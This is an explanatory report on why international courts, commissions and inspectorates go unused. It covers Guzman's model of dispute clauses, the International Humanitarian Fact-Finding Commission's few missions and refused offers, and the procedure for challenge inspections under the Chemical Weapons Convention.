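# Why some international bodies go unused, and what that means for proposed AI agencies

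## What it means for an international body to go unused

International bodies are organizations, such as courts, commissions and inspectorates, that states create by agreement to settle disputes, investigate alleged treaty breaches, inspect weapons sites, lend money or set technical standards. Some are busy. Others have rules of procedure, a list of judges or experts and a small office but almost no work, because the states that negotiated and ratified the founding treaty take their disputes elsewhere or leave them unresolved.

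International bodies go unused for several reasons, and disuse is not always a failure, though it seems odd when a new treaty body takes years of negotiation and a round of national ratifications to create. Telling the cases apart requires knowing who can start a body's work, what drawbacks a state faces in asking it to act, and where else that state could go.

### Consent and what follows from it

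A national court can hear a case without the defendant's permission, but no comparable authority stands above states, so an international body has only the powers that states have granted it. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, can hear a dispute only if one or more states submit it and the states involved have accepted the court's jurisdiction, meaning its legal power to decide the case.

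States can accept the Court's jurisdiction in several ways. Two states may sign a special agreement to submit a particular dispute to the Court. A treaty may contain a clause that sends disputes about its meaning to the Court, as more than 300 treaties do. A state may also make a general declaration under the "optional clause," accepting the Court's jurisdiction toward every other state that has made one. The declaration can include reservations that limit how long it lasts or exclude whole categories of dispute.

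A *jurisdiction trigger* is the condition that must hold before a body may act, such as a request, a vote or the consent of the accused state. Under a special agreement, the trigger is the signature of both governments. *Advance consent* is a state's agreement, before any dispute exists, that a body may act in future cases against it, such as an optional-clause declaration. *Sovereignty cost* is the secrecy, freedom of action or control a state loses when an outside body acts on its affairs or gains a precedent for doing so. For example, a government that admits foreign investigators to an air base to disprove one accusation also lets them see whatever else is there. An *alternative forum* is any other route to the same end, such as another court, direct talks, sanctions, national courts or a state's own intelligence. A government that suspects its neighbour of hiding a weapons plant, for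 example, may prefer to study satellite photographs.

Powerful states usually have more alternatives to an international body than weak ones do. In a workshop on international organizations in Vienna, summarised by Langlet-Uranüs, Andersen and colleagues (2026), Kiyan Hakim argued that major powers can comply with an institution, turn it to their own purposes, or go around it. Their choice seems to depend partly on how much the issue affects their security and on how central they are to the network that the institution governs. Hakim's example is global finance, where the flow of money and the institutions that regulate it depend heavily on United States policy.

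### Four situations that look alike

The term *unused body* covers bodies that have never done what their founders created them to do, either because no state has invoked them or because every attempt has failed at a preliminary stage. It also covers bodies that have acted only once or twice in several decades. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission and the OSCE Court of Conciliation and Arbitration have each had no cases or almost none. Even one case matters, because it shows that a body can be invoked successfully and gives some idea of the conditions under which this happens. Without one, it is unclear whether the body would function at all.

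The number of cases a body has handled should also be compared with the number it could have handled. One case would be a good record for a commission if only two accidents of the type it covers had ever happened, but a poor record for a court whose members had fought over hundreds of questions it could have answered.

A *bypassed body* is one that states used, perhaps heavily, and later disabled or went around. Its past cases are evidence that the trigger worked and that governments once thought the results worth having, so an explanation of its disuse has to identify what changed. A body that never had a case may instead have gone unused because of its original design.

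A body can also go unused because it works. If a state complies with a treaty because it expects a tribunal to rule against it otherwise, or settles a claim because it expects to lose, the tribunal has had its effect without a hearing. Nobody can distinguish this from irrelevance by looking only at the docket. Telling them apart requires evidence of how often breaches occur in the body's field, whether states threaten to invoke it, and whether they settle once someone does. *The Cost of Credibility*, by the law professor Andrew Guzman (2002), reports that between 35 and 40 percent of the cases that states filed at the World Trade Organization were settled before a panel of adjudicators took them up. States reached those settlements under a system that also heard many cases to the end. Where disputes are frequent and no state has ever filed a case, the claim that the body prevents them is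 much weaker.

### How often organizations fall idle

The best numbers concern whole organizations. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) classifies 70 international economic organizations for each year they existed between 1948 and 2013. All of them had a secretariat, meaning a permanent office with staff, and aimed at least at free trade among their members. The classification depends on whether the organization met, according to the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, and whether its members traded with each other as much as a gravity model predicts. A gravity model estimates trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language.

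An organization counted as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It counted as a "zombie" if it still met or kept its listing in the *Yearbook* but its members traded less than predicted, and as dead if the *Yearbook* did not list it or listed it as inactive. Across all the years, about 52 percent of the organizations were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead.

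The trade test can err in both directions. An organization may count as alive because its members trade briskly for reasons unrelated to it, while one that has moved on to other work can look comatose. The Economic Community of West African States, which its members founded in 1975 to integrate their economies, never achieved much in trade, but it intervened in the Liberian civil war in 1990 and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Gray acknowledges that the measure is blunt and finds that it agrees well with other researchers' ratings.

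Dormant organizations can also revive. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic grouping in North Africa, fell into disuse in the 1990s amid quarrels between its members. In 2012, after the Arab Spring, it met in full for the first time in eighteen years. Gray notes that founders could in principle set up an organization to lie idle until they need it, and that this happens more often in security than in trade.

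A longer historical count covers only whether organizations have died. Of 561 intergovernmental organizations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218, or 39 percent, had ceased to exist by 2015. The count includes only organizations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. It treats an organization as dead if its members dissolved it, its treaty expired, it merged with another or was replaced by a successor, or it showed no activity for ten years. The last of these, which lawyers call desuetude, accounts for 48 of the 218. Nearly half of the dead organizations handed their work to a successor or a merged organization, so the cooperation often outlasted the legal entity.

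The 39 percent and 10 percent figures are closer than they look. The 39 percent figure is cumulative and covers every organization over two centuries that included two world wars. The 10 percent figure is the share of economic organizations that were dead across a run of years after 1948, and Gray counts stagnant ones separately.

Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, has since proposed a framework that tracks the direction in which an organization is moving, using four states: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. An analyst checks whether the organization's meetings and activities are each rising, steady or falling against its own recent baseline, and infers the state from the combination. For instance, falling activity with steady meetings suggests stagnation, and a fall in both suggests decline. For courts and tribunals, Gray suggests measures of case resolution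 instead.

The framework does not rank bodies by merit. A stagnant body may be in what Gray calls "politically useful dormancy", in which a skeleton operation keeps legal authority and institutional memory alive at low cost until politics shifts. Gray also asks analysts to separate weak political demand, where members will not authorize action, from weak capacity, where members want action but the staff cannot deliver it. More money helps only with weak capacity. The baseline method works poorly for a body that no state has ever invoked, because zero cases every year counts as steady activity. The framework therefore classes such a body as stagnant whether it is a sensible reserve or a mistake.

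All of these figures count whole organizations rather than the individual powers within them. An inspectorate with a full calendar of scheduled visits would be classed as alive even if no member had ever invoked its power to search a suspected site at short notice. The historical count also leaves out tribunals without permanent staff and bodies that existing organizations created, both of which are common among the institutions states set up for disputes and investigations. So the base rates indicate roughly how common dormancy is, but they don't give the odds that a given court or inspection power will go unused.

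### Why states avoid binding themselves

Some international bodies go unused partly because states usually do not consent in advance to have a third party decide their disputes. Guzman surveyed 100 treaties from the United Nations Treaty Series and found that 80 had no mandatory dispute clause. A clause counted as mandatory only if the parties had agreed on the procedure before a dispute arose and a disinterested third party would decide it. Clauses that called only for negotiation or for conciliation, in which a panel proposes a settlement that the states may refuse, did not count.

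This is strange to someone who studies contracts, because two parties who want each other to keep a promise would normally welcome an easy way to increase the penalty for breaking it. Legal scholars had offered two main explanations, that states want to keep control of their disputes and that they fear losing. Guzman finds both inadequate. A dispute settlement clause does not stop states from negotiating, since it applies only when one side gives up on talks. A state that signs many agreements will win some cases and lose others, and a government that finds a judgment intolerable can ignore it and accept the harm to its reputation, which limits how much it can lose.

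Guzman's own explanation is based on how states are penalized for breaking treaties. Inside a country, a party that breaks a contract pays damages, so its loss is the other side's gain. Between states, the main penalty is a loss of reputation. When a tribunal announces that a state broke its word, other governments trust that state less, but the injured state receives almost nothing. Retaliatory trade barriers usually have the same defect because they also hurt the country that imposes them. A dispute clause improves compliance, but it therefore also leaves the two states jointly worse off whenever a breach still happens. When they sign, neither knows for certain which of them will break the treaty, so both have reason to care about that joint loss.

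Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement is worth 100 to its members together if they keep it and 0 if one of them breaks it. Without a dispute body they keep it 80 percent of the time, so its expected value is 80. With a dispute body, the findings after a breach leave the members worse off by a further 30. If the body raises compliance to 90 percent, the agreement is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 30 = 87, and the members are better off with the body. If compliance rises only to 82 percent, the agreement is worth 0.82 × 100 − 0.18 × 30 = 76.6, and they are better off without it.

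In general, write W for the value of a kept agreement, p for the chance that the members keep it without a body, g for the increase in that chance that the body brings, and R for the extra loss at each breach. With a broken agreement worth nothing, the body pays when

g × W > (1 − p − g) × R.

With W = 100, p = 0.8 and R = 30, the compliance rate has to rise from 80 to about 84.6 percent for the body to break even. Guzman's full condition also includes a small reputational gain for states that sign a clause at all. It also covers cases where one state is more likely than the other to breach, which gives that state a reason to refuse the clause.

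The most important prediction is that dispute clauses should be rarer in military agreements than in routine commercial ones. A government that faces a grave threat or a very large prize will break a treaty whatever a tribunal announces, so the clause does little to prevent a breach (g is close to zero) and only adds to the damage. Clauses should also be rarer where a tribunal is likely to misread the facts or stretch the text. This may be one reason why few states have used the optional clause of the International Court of Justice, which covers any question of international law. Clauses should be more common where the remedy is money paid by one party to the other. In Guzman's survey, 12 of the 20 treaties with a mandatory clause were bilateral investment treaties, which provide compensation when a state expropriates a foreign firm.

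That last fact fits the theory well, but a survey of 100 treaties, none later than 1998, shows little more than that clauses are rare. R and g are hard to observe, and Guzman concedes that there is no satisfactory model of how reputation depends on the other quantities.

Guzman also rejects sovereignty as an explanation because the word is too vague to explain why states accept some clauses and refuse others. That objection is fair, but it has less force against a specific loss such as secrecy, which a state can suffer even when it has kept its promise. If inspections in the earlier example, where the body raises compliance to 90 percent, also reduce the agreement's value by 8 through lost secrets whenever members turn out to have complied, the agreement is worth 0.9 × 92 − 0.1 × 30 = 79.8. This is slightly less than it was worth without any body, so losses to compliant states can cancel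 a real gain in compliance.

### Creating a body and using it

Guzman's theory covers the commitments states make before a dispute, not the later choice to use a tribunal once a dispute has begun. Guzman allows that the wish for control and the fear of losing may explain the later choice better than the earlier one. A state can easily commit to a tribunal and then not use it. Foreign ministries create a body in general terms, years ahead, often with some other country in mind as the likely defendant. Later, a particular government must decide whether to use it against a particular opponent, and by then the drawbacks are concrete.

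The decisions are also linked, because Guzman's calculation assumes that somebody will call on the body after a breach. If everyone expects that nobody will, the threat of a finding deters no one and the extra loss never arises. Membership then has little benefit and little downside, which may help explain why states sign up to procedures they have no plans to use.

A simple inequality describes the later choice. A state with a grievance uses a body when

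q × V − C > A.

Here q is the chance that the trigger lets the body act, V is what the state expects to gain if the body acts, C is what the state loses by asking, and A is the value of its best alternative. The inequality is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented.

| Situation | q | V | C | A | q × V − C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 15 | The state uses the body |
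| The accused state can often block the case | 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 | The state bypasses it |
| Asking becomes more costly | 1 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | The state bypasses it |
| A better alternative appears | 1 | 20 | 5 | 16 | 15 | The state bypasses it |

The body is no worse in the last three rows than before, since its judges are as able and its findings would still be worth 20. If only one number changes from its starting value, the state stops asking once q falls to 0.75, C rises to 10 or A rises to 15.

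The letters correspond to the terms above. Advance consent raises q because the accused state has already agreed and cannot simply refuse. C includes fees, but the larger items are usually political. An open accusation invites retaliation, may expose the intelligence behind it, and sets a precedent that others can use against the accuser. The state that asks therefore bears a sovereignty cost, as does the state under investigation. A is the value of the best alternative forum, including the option of doing nothing. V depends on whether the result binds the other side and whether that side is likely to comply.

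The inequality assumes that a state loses its alternative if its request fails. Sometimes a state can try the body, fail to meet the threshold and return to talks, losing only the cost of asking. The condition then becomes q × (V − A) > C. With q = 0.5, both sides equal 5, so the state would be indifferent instead of clearly better off elsewhere. The choice therefore depends partly on how much a failed request harms later diplomacy.

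The same arithmetic shows how a body can be idle because it works. Suppose that without any body, talks would bring the aggrieved state 10. With the starting numbers, it could get 15 by going to the body, and its opponent knows this. The opponent may then offer a settlement worth 16. The aggrieved state accepts, and the body hears no case, but its existence has improved the settlement by 6. Guzman argues that if nothing hindered bargaining, states would always settle in light of what they expected from the tribunal, and the tribunal would never sit. In practice, bargaining between states is hindered, partly because voters may see a settlement as surrender, while a leader who loses before a tribunal can blame the judges.

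If the accused state can block half of all cases, the body offers the aggrieved state only 5. That is less than the 10 it would get from talks anyway, so threatening to use the body doesn't change the settlement. Neither body hears any cases, but only the one with a dependable trigger has influenced the settlement. The treaty text usually shows which kind a body is. Where the accused state must consent to each case after the dispute has begun, the strength of the threat depends on its willingness to consent.

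## The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission (IHFFC) is a standing panel of fifteen experts, including judges, doctors, diplomats and military officers, who can investigate alleged violations of the laws of war. States created it through Article 90 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expands on the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians in wartime. The Commission was established in 1991, once the required twenty states had accepted its authority to investigate. It then went twenty-six years without an investigation, and Frits Kalshoven, its president from 1997 to 2001, called it a "sleeping beauty".

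Article 90 gives the Commission two tasks. It may investigate allegations that someone has seriously violated the Conventions or the Protocol, including the worst violations, which the treaties call grave breaches. It may also use its *good offices* to restore "an attitude of respect" for those treaties. Good offices are the help that a neutral party offers to states in a dispute without having the power to decide it.

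The conditions for an inquiry are a compromise. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol between 1974 and 1977, one group of states insisted on compulsory inquiries and another considered them an intolerable encroachment on sovereignty. The final text lets each state accept inquiries in advance or decide case by case. Anna Braverman reports in *Fact-Finding in International Law* (2026) that many commissioners believe the negotiators set the conditions so high so that the Commission would never operate. Some negotiators may have hoped for that, but the two camps would have reached much the same text without any such plan.

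### How an inquiry starts

A state that ratifies the Protocol accepts inquiries only if it also deposits a separate declaration, and the effect of that declaration depends on which other states have made one.

Under Article 90(2)(a), if two states at war have both made declarations, either can ask the Commission to investigate the other. Each has consented in advance, so the accused state has no veto. According to Braverman and The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, a reference work from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), a state outside the war can also request an investigation if it has made a declaration. The wording supports this reading, because a declaration applies toward "any other High Contracting Party accepting the same obligation", whether or not that party is fighting.

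If only one of the two states has made a declaration, Article 90(2)(d) applies, and the Commission can act on a belligerent's request "only with the consent of the other Party or Parties concerned". Braverman accepts this when the state with the declaration makes the request, but writes that the Commission does not need the other side's specific consent when the request comes from the state without one.

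The treaty does not support Braverman's reading. A declaration binds a state only toward others that have accepted the same obligation by making one, so the request falls under Article 90(2)(d), which requires the other side's consent. Celia Schmadl explains in *The Sleeping Beauty Has Awoken* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that treating a general declaration as consent to a particular case would "introduce an element of inequality". Palestine made a declaration in 2018 and Israel has never made one. On Braverman's reading, Israel could have Palestinian conduct investigated without Palestine's agreement, while Palestine could not do the same to Israel. States would then be better off not making declarations, since they could use the Commission against states that had made them and remain immune themselves.

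An organization that is not fighting cannot start an inquiry itself. Only states can make declarations, and an authoritative 1987 commentary on the Protocol limits requests to states as well. Article 90(2)(d) uses the looser phrase "a Party to the conflict", which the Commission interpreted in 2015 to include non-state actors, even international organizations, if they are parties to the conflict. A charity or monitoring mission normally is not a party, so it has to persuade a state to request an inquiry.

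The procedure is also demanding for a state that does request an inquiry. A chamber of seven, including one member chosen by each side, hears the case and must show the parties its evidence so that they can challenge it. The requesting state advances the expenses and later recovers money from the accused side. The Commission may publish its findings only if all the parties to the conflict request it, so the accused side can block publication even when the allegations are proved.

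### Kunduz and Luhansk

On 3 October 2015 a United States aircraft bombed an MSF hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 22 staff and patients by the count at the time. MSF asked the Commission to investigate and wrote to all 76 states that had then made declarations, hoping one would make a formal request. According to a BuzzFeed News report that week, the Commission's president, Gisela Perren-Klingler, explained that "MSF is not a state" and that the Commission could not go on a mission unless a member state asked.

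A request from one of those 76 states would not have been enough, because neither the United States nor Afghanistan had made a declaration. Under Article 90(2)(d), the request therefore had to come from a party to the conflict, with the consent of the others concerned. The Commission's authority was also in doubt, because the Protocol covers wars between states and this was a war against the Taliban inside one country. The Commission had announced in 1996 that it would act in internal wars if the parties agreed, but not every state accepts that it may. The Commission offered its services to both governments. The United States declined, acknowledged responsibility for the strike and relied on its own military investigation, part of which it later declassified.

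The Commission's first investigation began two years later. On 23 April 2017 an explosion destroyed an armoured vehicle near the village of Pryshyb, in a rebel-held part of Ukraine's Luhansk province. The vehicle belonged to monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional security body whose 57 members include Russia and Ukraine. The blast killed a paramedic and injured two monitors. On 18 May the OSCE's secretary general signed a memorandum with the Commission for an independent forensic investigation.

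Alfredo Labbé, a Chilean ambassador and the Commission's vice-president, led the team. He chose its members from the Commission's proposals in consultation with the OSCE. The team interviewed witnesses, inspected the site and the vehicle, and analysed the injuries, though some evidence had disappeared before they arrived. They concluded that the most likely cause was a Russian-made TM-62M anti-tank mine, probably laid only a day or two earlier.

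The investigators thought it unlikely that the mine was meant for the monitors, who seldom used that road and had planned the trip at the last minute. But civilians were widely known to use it often, so any recent mine-laying there violated the laws of war. The team did not assign criminal responsibility. The full report went to the OSCE's Permanent Council, where Russia and Ukraine both have seats, and the OSCE published a summary in September 2017.

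Braverman credits the investigation with calming relations between the OSCE, Russia and Ukraine, which let the monitors keep working and made private talks about mines possible. The finding that nobody had targeted the monitors may well have helped. But Braverman worked from the public summary and gives no record of the talks.

### What Russia and Ukraine did not ask for

Braverman argues that the Commission could not have run the Luhansk mission as a formal inquiry, because the OSCE was not a party to the conflict and Russia did not recognize the Commission's competence. This is correct about the OSCE, but Russia withdrew its recognition only in 2019, according to Braverman's footnote. In 2017, Russia's and Ukraine's declarations recognizing the Commission's competence were both in force. Ukraine's dates from 1989 or 1990, depending on the source.

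The automatic route was therefore open. Ukraine and Russia could each have asked for an inquiry into the other's conduct without any further consent. If outside states can ask, any of the other 74 states with declarations could have done so too, and many of them belonged to the OSCE. But no state was willing to sign the request for the mission. Russia might have objected that it was not a party to the fighting in eastern Ukraine, as it maintained at the time. But other states and United Nations bodies already recognized an international armed conflict between the two countries, so the objection would at most have delayed the formation of a chamber.

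The clearest test came the following year, after Russian forces fired on and seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait on 25 November 2018. Nine days later the Commission offered its services to both governments in identical letters. Both refused, although their declarations were still in force.

Charles Garraway, a former member of the Commission, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission and Gaza* (2024) that two states with declarations never came into conflict during the Commission's early decades. That may explain why states did not use the Commission in the 1990s and 2000s, but not why they did not use it from 2014 to 2019. In the earlier inequality, q was close to 1 for Ukraine, so the reasons must lie in the value of an inquiry, its cost and the alternatives.

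An inquiry was probably worth little to Ukraine because of the secrecy rule. As Garraway notes, public denunciation has become a weapon of war, and a confidential finding is useless for that purpose. Requesting an inquiry was also risky, because Russia could have made counter-requests. United Nations human rights monitors reported in 2017 that all sides were still laying mines, so an investigation of mine-laying could have implicated Ukrainian forces too. Ukraine also had alternatives. Its security service had opened a criminal investigation into the Pryshyb explosion, which prosecutors treated as terrorism, and the United Nations monitors had been publishing reports on the conflict since 2014.

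Cristina Azzarello and Matthieu Niederhauser, writing on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2018, give three reasons why the Commission went unused for so long: states do not want facts exposed, the Commission lacks the backing of a large organization, and few people know about it. The third reason can hardly apply to foreign ministries, since the United Nations General Assembly has mentioned the Commission in a resolution every two years since 1984, and the Commission had written to Russia and Ukraine by December 2018.

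Russia withdrew its declaration in October 2019, citing among other reasons a growing risk that unscrupulous states would abuse the Commission's powers. A government has little reason to leave a procedure it thinks nobody will use, so Russia may have taken the automatic route seriously even though no case had come through it. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine could no longer force an inquiry on it.

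### Gaza and the good-offices route

On 1 April 2024 Israeli missiles struck a convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza and killed seven aid workers. The Israeli military concluded that it had mistaken one of them for a gunman. It dismissed two senior officers and reprimanded two more. Within a week the Commission offered its good offices to the states whose citizens had died: Australia, Canada, Palestine, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Poland accepted on 11 April. On 20 June it signed a memorandum under which the Commission would establish the facts of the incident and reaffirm the applicable law.

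The Government of Poland's three-sentence notice, *Report of the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission* (2025), records that the Commission delivered a confidential report on 18 October 2024. According to the Commission, the Polish government approved of the report. The public record does not show what the investigators found or whether Israel gave them any evidence.

Poland's acceptance is unusual. The main offers that the Commission has made since 2015 are these:

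| Date | Subject | States approached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Bombing of the Kunduz hospital | United States, Afghanistan | United States declined |
| 2016 | Attacks on schools and hospitals in northern Syria | Syria | Not accepted |
| December 2018 | Kerch Strait incident | Russia, Ukraine | Both refused |
| October 2020 | War in Nagorno-Karabakh | Armenia, Azerbaijan | No reply |
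| December 2020 | War in Tigray | Ethiopia | No reply |
| June 2021 | War in Yemen | Yemen | No reply |
| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Russia, Ukraine | No reply |
| November 2023 | War in Gaza | Israel, Palestine | No mission followed |
| April 2024 | World Central Kitchen convoy | Six states whose citizens died | Poland accepted |

Every offer the Commission made to a government at war failed, though Palestine may be an exception, since its 2024 answer is unpublished. The two missions went ahead because the OSCE and Poland, which were not fighting, agreed to them. Each had lost someone in the incident investigated, and neither had troops there whose conduct a counter-request could expose, so asking posed almost no risk to their sovereignty.

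Neither mission would have met the conditions for a formal inquiry. The OSCE and Poland were not parties to the conflicts, and Israel had made no declaration and had not publicly consented. The Commission classified both missions as good offices, which in its view do not require the consent of the warring parties. Whether Article 90 permits this is open to dispute.

The argument that the consent conditions apply only to inquiries, and not to good offices, rests on the wording of Article 90. Article 90(2)(a) refers to the Commission's competence "to enquire", and Article 90(2)(d) requires consent before the Commission institutes an "enquiry". The provision on fact-finding also uses "enquire", whereas the good-offices provision uses "facilitate". Later practice gives this reading some support. Since 2004 the General Assembly's resolutions have mentioned good offices in a separate paragraph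 from inquiries, and since 2018 they have noted the Luhansk mission with approval. Under the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, practice that the parties agree on is evidence of what a treaty means, although the General Assembly includes many states that have not joined the Protocol.

Opponents can point to the order of Article 90. Paragraph 2(a) sets out how states accept the Commission's competence, and the distinction between inquiry and good offices comes afterwards, which suggests that both are parts of one procedure. The Commission's own rules support this reading, since under Rule 28 it considers good offices after an inquiry, when it draws up its report. Françoise Krill, an ICRC legal adviser, wrote in 1991 that the Commission could not restore respect for the law without first assessing the facts. Opponents can also cite the negotiations, because states that fought over compulsory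 inquiry are unlikely to have meant to allow inquiries without consent under another name.

Other lawyers have tried to fit the missions into the consent rules. Azzarello and Niederhauser suppose that the Commission treated the Luhansk request as a case under Article 90(2)(d), and that Ukraine must have consented in some form because the work took place on its territory. Schmadl argues that one victim's state can consent on behalf of all the victims, so Poland could do so for the dead aid workers. But Schmadl also holds that the alleged perpetrator and the state where the incident occurred must consent, and in August 2024 found no evidence that Israel or Palestine had done so. Garraway thinks the Polish mission is hard to fit within the strict terms of the treaty.

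The argument from the verb holds for mediation and private advice, which are good offices in the normal sense and need only the agreement of whoever receives them. It is harder to apply to a forensic examination of a bomb site. If calling an inquiry "good offices" removed the need for consent, Article 90(2)(d) would restrict very little. Braverman, who welcomes the practice, concedes that the Luhansk mission was in effect an inquiry and warns that hostile states could challenge it on that ground. Correcting the Commission would take a resolution of the General Assembly or the Security Council, an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice or a new negotiation over the Protocol, all of which Braverman considers unlikely.

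An accused state also loses less from such a mission than from a formal inquiry. It has no duty to cooperate, and the report goes to whoever requested it. These features make the missions tolerable to accused states but limit their value. Whether an attack was lawful often depends on what the attacker knew and expected, which a mission may never find out without the attacker's cooperation.

### What states use instead

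Governments that want an investigation of a war usually go to the United Nations. By Braverman's count, its bodies have authorized 79 inquiries since 1963. The Human Rights Council, an elected body of 47 states, authorized 36 of them. The High Commissioner for Human Rights authorized 13, the Secretary-General 10, the Security Council 8, the former Commission on Human Rights 7 and the General Assembly 5. Only five of the 79 had the express consent of the state under investigation: Burundi in 1993, Togo and the Ivory Coast in 2000, Colombia in 2002 and Timor-Leste in 2006.

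Many of these 79 inquiries concerned repression in peacetime, which the Commission could not have investigated. But they show how much easier it is to start an inquiry when a vote or an official's decision can trigger it. The Human Rights Council set up an inquiry into the war in Ukraine on 4 March 2022, eight days after the full-scale invasion. The Commission wrote to Russia and Ukraine the same month and got no answer. By October the Council's investigators had published a report that drew on 191 interviews and found that Russian forces had carried out indiscriminate attacks in Chernihiv.

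United Nations inquiries also reach states that would refuse the Commission. The United States turned down the Commission's offer to investigate in Kunduz in 2015. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity. In October another UN inquiry accused Israel of the crime against humanity of extermination in the West Bank, AFP reported in *UN probe accuses Israel of 'extermination' in West Bank* (2026).

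The Commission belongs to the tradition of the Hague commissions of inquiry of 1899 and 1907, which states set up by mutual consent to calm their disputes. Garraway argues that it arrived too late. It was established in 1991, just before the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda turned attention to holding perpetrators to account, and a confidential body had little to contribute to that.

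However, United Nations inquiries can lack access to the military information needed to judge an attack, a serious weakness that the Commission could in principle make up for. In the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* (2025), Garraway gives the example of a 1991 Gulf War air strike on the Al Firdos bunker in Iraq, which reportedly killed more than 500 people. American intelligence had identified the bunker as a command centre and apparently did not know that civilians were sheltering inside. Judging the strike requires knowing what the planners knew, and armies classify that information. A United Nations group on Yemen, of which Garraway was a member, could not see Saudi Arabia's targeting records and found it nearly impossible to rule on individual strikes unless the Saudis had admitted fault. The group instead examined whether the number of mistaken strikes showed a failure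 to take precautions.

Braverman expects that belligerents would share more with a confidential panel of specialists in the laws of war. This is plausible because confidentiality gives them less to lose by cooperating. But no formal inquiry has tested it, and a state that does not want to share information can refuse the panel outright.

### Membership

In 2025 the IHFFC told the General Assembly's legal committee that 78 of the Protocol's 175 parties had made declarations, most recently Andorra and Honduras. The number was 76 at the time of the Kunduz bombing ten years earlier. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom takes part. China, France and the United States have never made declarations, nor have India, Iran and Israel.

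At a conference of governments and the Red Cross movement in December 2019, opposition from some states also kept a call for states to recognize the Commission's competence out of the final text, although 31 states and national committees made a separate pledge of support. The Commission's members still elect its experts. Mukhina reported in *Backed by 43 of 70 states* (2026) that their governments met in Bern on 20 November 2026 to fill seats for the next five years, and that the Ukrainian Nataliia Hendel won one.

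No case after the Polish one has become public. The Commission's 2025 statement lists only Luhansk and Gaza, and Braverman counts the same two. The Commission also offered in that statement to help the United Nations whenever a warring party attacks UN peacekeepers. As in Luhansk and Gaza, the request would come from an organization or state that had lost people in a war it was not fighting.

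## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they hold. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks whether they comply. Its inspectors belong to a permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General. An Executive Council of 41 member states supervises the daily work, and all members meet at a yearly Conference.

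The OPCW has two main inspection powers. A *routine inspection* is a scheduled check of a site that the host state has declared, such as a weapons store or a chemical plant. The OPCW carried out 6,600 of these between April 1997 and October 2017 (Greengarden, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*), and its total for all inspections had passed 7,000 by 2019 (Trapp, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2019). A *challenge inspection* takes place at short notice, at any site, because another member suspects a breach. By 2019, no state had ever requested one, according to Trapp, who advised on the treaty's negotiation and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years. No request has become public since.

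Challenge inspections come with much less notice than routine ones. According to a table of United States rules on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations, most American chemical plants get either 48 or 120 hours' warning before routine inspectors reach the site. For a challenge inspection, the government gets 12 hours' warning before the team lands.

### How a request works

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives any member the right to request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location" in another member's territory or under its control. States consent to these inspections in advance by joining the treaty, without the separate declaration that the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission requires.

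In its request, the requesting state must give the name of the accused state, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the observer it wants to send. It must also explain its concern, including which provisions the accused state may have broken and the information behind the suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the accused state has to be told, which preserves some surprise.

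A state needs little evidence to request a challenge inspection. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop in which 28 experts from eight countries worked through an imaginary case. They noted that the treaty requires only a "concern" about compliance, sets no evidentiary threshold and does not require a state to reveal its sources. A state must refrain from unfounded requests, but it can act on much less than conclusive proof.

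The Director-General checks that the request is complete and picks the team, which cannot include nationals of either state. The Verification Annex, a long technical supplement to the treaty, then sets the timetable. For a site that the accused state has never declared, it runs as follows:

| Hours after the team lands | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The accused state receives the request and the location |
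| 0 | The team hands over its mandate |
| 12 | The accused state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The accused state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | The team reaches the perimeter |
| 108 | The team gets access inside it |
| About 192 | The inspection ends, unless the accused state agrees to extend it |

An accused state that uses all the time allowed can keep inspectors out of a site for 120 hours (five days) after it learns where they are going, but it must let them reach the perimeter sooner. There they may photograph traffic, take soil and air samples in a band 50 metres wide, and inspect departing vehicles subject to limits on access. Private cars and people leaving on foot are exempt, so an employee could drive out with incriminating documents.

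Much of the early argument would be about the perimeter. Greengarden expects that Syria would have proposed a narrower one than the United States wanted, but the Annex requires any alternative perimeter to include all of the requested one. An accused state would more likely propose a larger perimeter, which would keep inspectors farther from sensitive buildings while they watch the exits and give the state more places to hide things. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the accused state's perimeter becomes final.

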